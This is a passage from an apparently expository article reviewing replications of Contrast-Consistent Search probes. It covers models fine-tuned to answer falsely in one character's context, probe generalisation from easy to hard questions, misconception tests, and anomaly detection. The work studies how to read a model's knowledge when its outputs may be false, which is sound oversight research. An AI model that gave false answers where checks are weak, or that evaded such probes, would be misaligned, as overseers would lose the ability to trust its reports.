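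They trained each probe on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested it on the hardest quarter of Bob's. This imitates a situation in which people can check a model's answers only on easy questions and the model may answer harder ones falsely. To score a probe, they calculated how much of the gap between Bob's answers and the truth it recovered:

G = (A − A_floor) / (A_ceiling − A_floor)

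Here A is the probe's AUROC on Bob's hard questions, where guessing scores 0.5. The floor, from a probe trained to predict Bob's answers, averages 0.53. The ceiling, from a probe trained with correct labels on Alice's questions, averages 0.87. A probe that reproduces Bob's errors should therefore have a G of about 0, and one that separates true from false as well as the ceiling probe has a G of 1.

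CCS recovered 0.54 of the gap on average, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.71. CRC-TPC also recovered 0.54. Logistic regression trained with labels on the same kind of contrast pairs recovered 0.75. The table gives G for nine datasets. It omits two on which the models barely learned Bob's errors, because the floor and ceiling are nearly equal there and the ratio is meaningless. The averages include both, because Mallen and colleagues averaged the AUROC values before computing the ratio.

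| Dataset | CCS trained on Alice's easy questions | CCS trained on all questions | Logistic regression with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.93 | 0.28 | 0.92 |
| Addition | 0.73 | 0.38 | 0.81 |
| Multiplication | 0.72 | 0.25 | 0.88 |
| Squaring | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Subtraction | 0.59 | 0.10 | 0.49 |
| Whether a city is in the Northern Hemisphere | 0.52 | 0.09 | 0.92 |
| Modular addition | 0.45 | −0.04 | 0.73 |
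| Inference | 0.35 | −0.04 | 0.86 |
| Science questions | 0.28 | −0.61 | 0.40 |
| Average | 0.54 | 0.15 | 0.75 |

The scoring is stricter than in the original experiments in one respect. Mallen and colleagues used Alice's labelled questions to decide which side of the CCS direction counted as true, then kept that choice for Bob. A probe that followed the model's output would have scored badly on Bob's questions, because its labels could not be reversed afterwards. However, they did use labels to choose the layer. For each probe, they took the earliest layer that achieved at least 95% of the best layer's improvement over guessing.

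CCS and CRC-TPC rarely switched to Bob's answers, and their accuracy on his questions depended closely on their accuracy on Alice's. The low CCS scores came mostly from probes that were already inaccurate on Alice's questions. Probes trained with labels were less predictable, because in later layers some followed the model's output instead of the truth. The CCS result is better evidence than the quiz with absurd answers that a CCS probe can read something other than the model's output.

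The experiment still can't show whether a probe detects truth or what most people would say, because most people would agree with Alice about a sum or a review. Some of the prompts are ambiguous too. One of the hemisphere questions is "Does Bob think that Lima is in the Northern hemisphere?", and the literally correct answer is the one Bob would give. This could be one reason CCS did much worse than the labelled probe on that dataset, but the gap was similar on the inference prompts, which contain no such wording.

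### Training on all the data

CCS needs no labels, so a user can train it on the questions nobody can answer. Mallen and colleagues tested this advantage by training CCS on all the questions, easy and hard, from both Alice and Bob. The average share of the gap it recovered fell from 0.54 to 0.15, while the share for CRC-TPC fell from 0.54 to 0.36. They conclude that the two methods don't benefit directly from being unsupervised, and that the methods' strength is a tendency to find directions that work in both contexts.

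With correct labels for Bob's questions, logistic regression reached an AUROC of 0.862 on them, almost the same as the 0.867 on Alice's, so the information about the right answers was present in both cases. The extra training data must therefore have led CCS to another direction. That direction could track whether a text gives the answer that the named character would give. This matches the truth in Alice's questions but not in Bob's, and it always takes opposite values for the two texts of a pair. The direction could also reflect a combination of the name and the answer token, as happened with "Banana" and "Shed" in the experiments by Farquhar and colleagues.

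The result weakens the reply to Roger that a user can include the hard questions in the training data. On these datasets, CCS usually did better on the hard questions when it had not trained on them. But to keep them out, a researcher has to know which questions are easy and when the model can be trusted, and that knowledge would often be enough to supply labels too.

Variety in wording caused an even larger drop. Mallen and colleagues tested Mistral 7B on questions that were each put into one of at least ten differently worded templates, chosen at random. The share of the gap that CCS recovered fell from 0.67 with a single template to −0.01, while the share for logistic regression on contrast pairs fell only from 0.87 to 0.83. When they put the varied texts inside a standard frame ending with "Is the statement factually correct?", CCS recovered 0.52 of the gap.

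The original probes performed steadily across wordings, but Burns and colleagues normalized each prompt separately and put the same questions into every prompt. If questions in many wordings are normalized with one shared pair of means, the differences between wordings stay in the data and can combine with the answer token. A standard ending makes the activations at that token more alike, which could explain why it helped.

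The training method mattered less. Most of the experiments used LoRA, a technique that changes a model's weights only slightly, which might leave an older representation of truth intact. When Mallen and colleagues trained all the weights instead, CCS recovered 0.58 of the gap, compared with 0.53 for LoRA on the same models. This makes it less likely that the results depend on light fine-tuning. However, these models learned simple rules for making mistakes, and nothing in their training rewarded hiding what they represented.

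Mallen and colleagues also used the probes to detect anomalies. They recorded the probes' outputs at every layer on Alice's easy questions, then measured how unusual the outputs were on new questions. With CCS probes, this distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of 0.90, close to the 0.95 of the best probes trained with labels. This method only has to detect that the model is processing a question differently, so it can work even if the probes are poor at finding the right answer.

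### Common misconceptions

TruthfulQA's questions about misconceptions can help test whether a probe only tracks what people believe. *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used CCS as a baseline on this dataset. The table compares the AUROC of CCS with those of a probe trained on labels and two methods based on the model's output, P(True) and semantic entropy. P(True) is the probability the model gives to "Yes" when asked whether an answer is correct. Semantic entropy measures how much the meaning varies across several answers the model generates.

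| Model | P(True) | Semantic entropy | CCS | Labelled probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.80 |
| GPT-2 Medium (355 million) | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.94 |

On the two larger models, CCS was far more accurate than the output-based methods and not far below the labelled probe. This looks like what Burns had hoped for, since the model's output favours a misconception while the CCS probe recovers the truth. It also shows that CCS can work well on autoregressive models. Mistral and Qwen2 differ from GPT-2 in training as well as size, because Cho and colleagues used versions trained to follow instructions.

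The set-up differs considerably from the original, however. Cho and colleagues paired a correct answer to each question with an incorrect one, so the texts in a pair can differ in many words, not just in a final "Yes" or "No". Writing such a pair also requires knowing the right answer. Their one-sentence description of CCS, in a list of unsupervised baselines, doesn't specify the order of the two answers or the normalization. If the correct answer always came first, normalization would remove most of the information about truth that a linear probe could use.

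The sign of the direction is also a problem, because each pair contains a truth and a misconception. A probe for what many people believe would separate the pairs as well as a probe for truth, but with true and false swapped. If researchers choose the sign with labels from the same dataset, both probes can get the same high score. To distinguish them, researchers would have to fix the sign on ordinary questions, where popular belief and truth agree, and then apply the probe unchanged to the misconceptions.

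Cho and colleagues found such a reversal when they trained labelled probes on TruthfulQA and tested them on HaluEval, a collection of correct and fabricated answers. For Llama-3.2-1B, the AUROC was 0.18, far below chance, although a probe trained on HaluEval itself reached 0.99. The scoring in the original transfer experiments would have hidden this reversal by turning 0.18 into 0.82.

Probes trained on TruthfulQA with labels also transferred poorly to three other datasets, with average scores between 0.39 and 0.66 depending on the model. Training on several datasets together raised the scores to between 0.73 and 0.91 on models that follow instructions. This supports the idea that many tasks share a direction, but suggests that a single dataset may not be enough to find it, even with labels.

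The advantage over the model's output was also specific to misconceptions. On ordinary questions about science, common sense and the accuracy of factual claims, P(True) scored between 0.93 and 0.95 with Qwen2-7B, and the best labelled method in Cho and colleagues' comparison scored between 0.91 and 0.97. An unsupervised probe therefore has little room to improve on the model's own answers to these questions.

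### Harmful and safe statements

In *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2025) applied CCS to statements about social groups and other sensitive topics. They tested 16 models with 110 million to 9 billion parameters, including versions of Llama 3 and Gemma. Each item pairs a harmful statement, such as "Women are too emotional to lead", with a safe one, such as "Women are effective leaders in many fields". In some items, one statement is the other with "not" added.

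They completed both statements with "Yes" and with "No", giving four texts per item, and trained an ordinary CCS probe on the "Yes"/"No" pairs. They then checked whether the probe rated safe statements as true and harmful ones as false. Accuracy reached 75% in 28% of the layers of models with at least two billion parameters, but in only 1.6% of the layers of smaller models. Versions trained to follow instructions or to detect harmful text did better than the base versions.

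These figures are not directly comparable with the original ones. Sadiekh and colleagues averaged ten training runs instead of keeping the one with the lowest loss, so failed runs can lower the result. They aimed to check the probe's consistency rather than to improve its accuracy, and the figures don't show whether CCS would beat prompting. A probe could also separate these statements by how socially acceptable they are. This is a realistic possibility because the most prominent contrast in Schouten and Bloem's COPA results seemed to be between good and bad events.

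To measure consistency, Sadiekh and colleagues defined a contradiction index, which is high when the probe accepts both statements of an item or rejects both:

C = p(safe, Yes) · p(harmful, Yes) + p(safe, No) · p(harmful, No)

In one of the paper's examples, the probabilities for "Yes" and "No" are 0.92 and 0.08 after the safe statement and 0.11 and 0.89 after the harmful one. This gives C = 0.92 · 0.11 + 0.08 · 0.89 ≈ 0.17. A probe that assigns 0.5 to all four texts has a C of 0.5. A probe that assigns all four a probability near zero also has a C near zero, so a low C does not guarantee a good probe.

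In the larger models, the median C was 0.41 among probes with at least 75% accuracy. A probe that always gave probabilities of 0.71 and 0.29 would have about the same C, so even the more accurate probes were on average closer to an uninformative probe than to the example. Roger found a similar inconsistency on new questions.

Negation is a useful test because a probe can easily respond to the word "not" instead of the meaning of the sentence. Sadiekh and colleagues cite Levinstein and Herrmann's *Still no lie detector for language models* (2024) as evidence that even probes trained with labels fail to generalize across negations. In their own negation dataset, "not" appears in 52.8% of the harmful statements and 47.5% of the safe ones, so a probe that detected only this word would classify about 53% of the statements correctly.

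As a control, they replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt", which changed the contradiction index in the larger models by 0.32 on average. Switching between negated and reworded pairs changed it by only 0.07. They conclude that the probes respond to the meaning of the negation. The control rules out a response to just an extra token. But without "not", the two statements of an item no longer have clearly opposite meanings, so a probe for social acceptability would lose its signal too.

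### Where CCS does well

CCS has been most reliable on sentiment tasks. It matched the labelled probe on sentiment in the models trained to make errors, and it did well on reviews in the original benchmark, in Byun and Baker's project and among Schouten and Bloem's nine datasets. Inference is more difficult: CCS recovered much less of the gap than the labelled probe did in the models trained to make errors, and Schouten and Bloem found unstable or near-chance results on two inference datasets. A review usually points clearly to one of two opposite answers, whereas judging an inference requires comparing two passages, and other differences between the texts may be more prominent than whether the conclusion follows.

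CCS did best when the questions shared a format and came from a context in which the model answered truthfully. Mixing wordings or characters reduced its accuracy sharply, and when Canavan and colleagues mixed mathematics with politics, CCS separated the two subjects instead of separating true from false. The questions people most need help with are unlikely to be this uniform.

Larger and more recent models generally gave better results, probably because they represent the right answers more clearly. The studies don't separate the effect of size from that of instruction training. These models also answer ordinary questions well, so CCS has less room to improve on their answers. CCS improved most on the models' own answers for misconceptions, where the details of the set-up are uncertain, and for T5, which had not been trained to answer prompts.

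The largest model in these replications has 12 billion parameters. Farquhar et al. and Canavan et al. ran CCS on models with 70 billion, Chinchilla (2022) and Llama 3.1 (2024). None of these studies tested a frontier model of 2026. CCS requires access to a model's activations, which companies usually don't give to users of their most capable systems, so probably only the developer or researchers with special access could run such a test.
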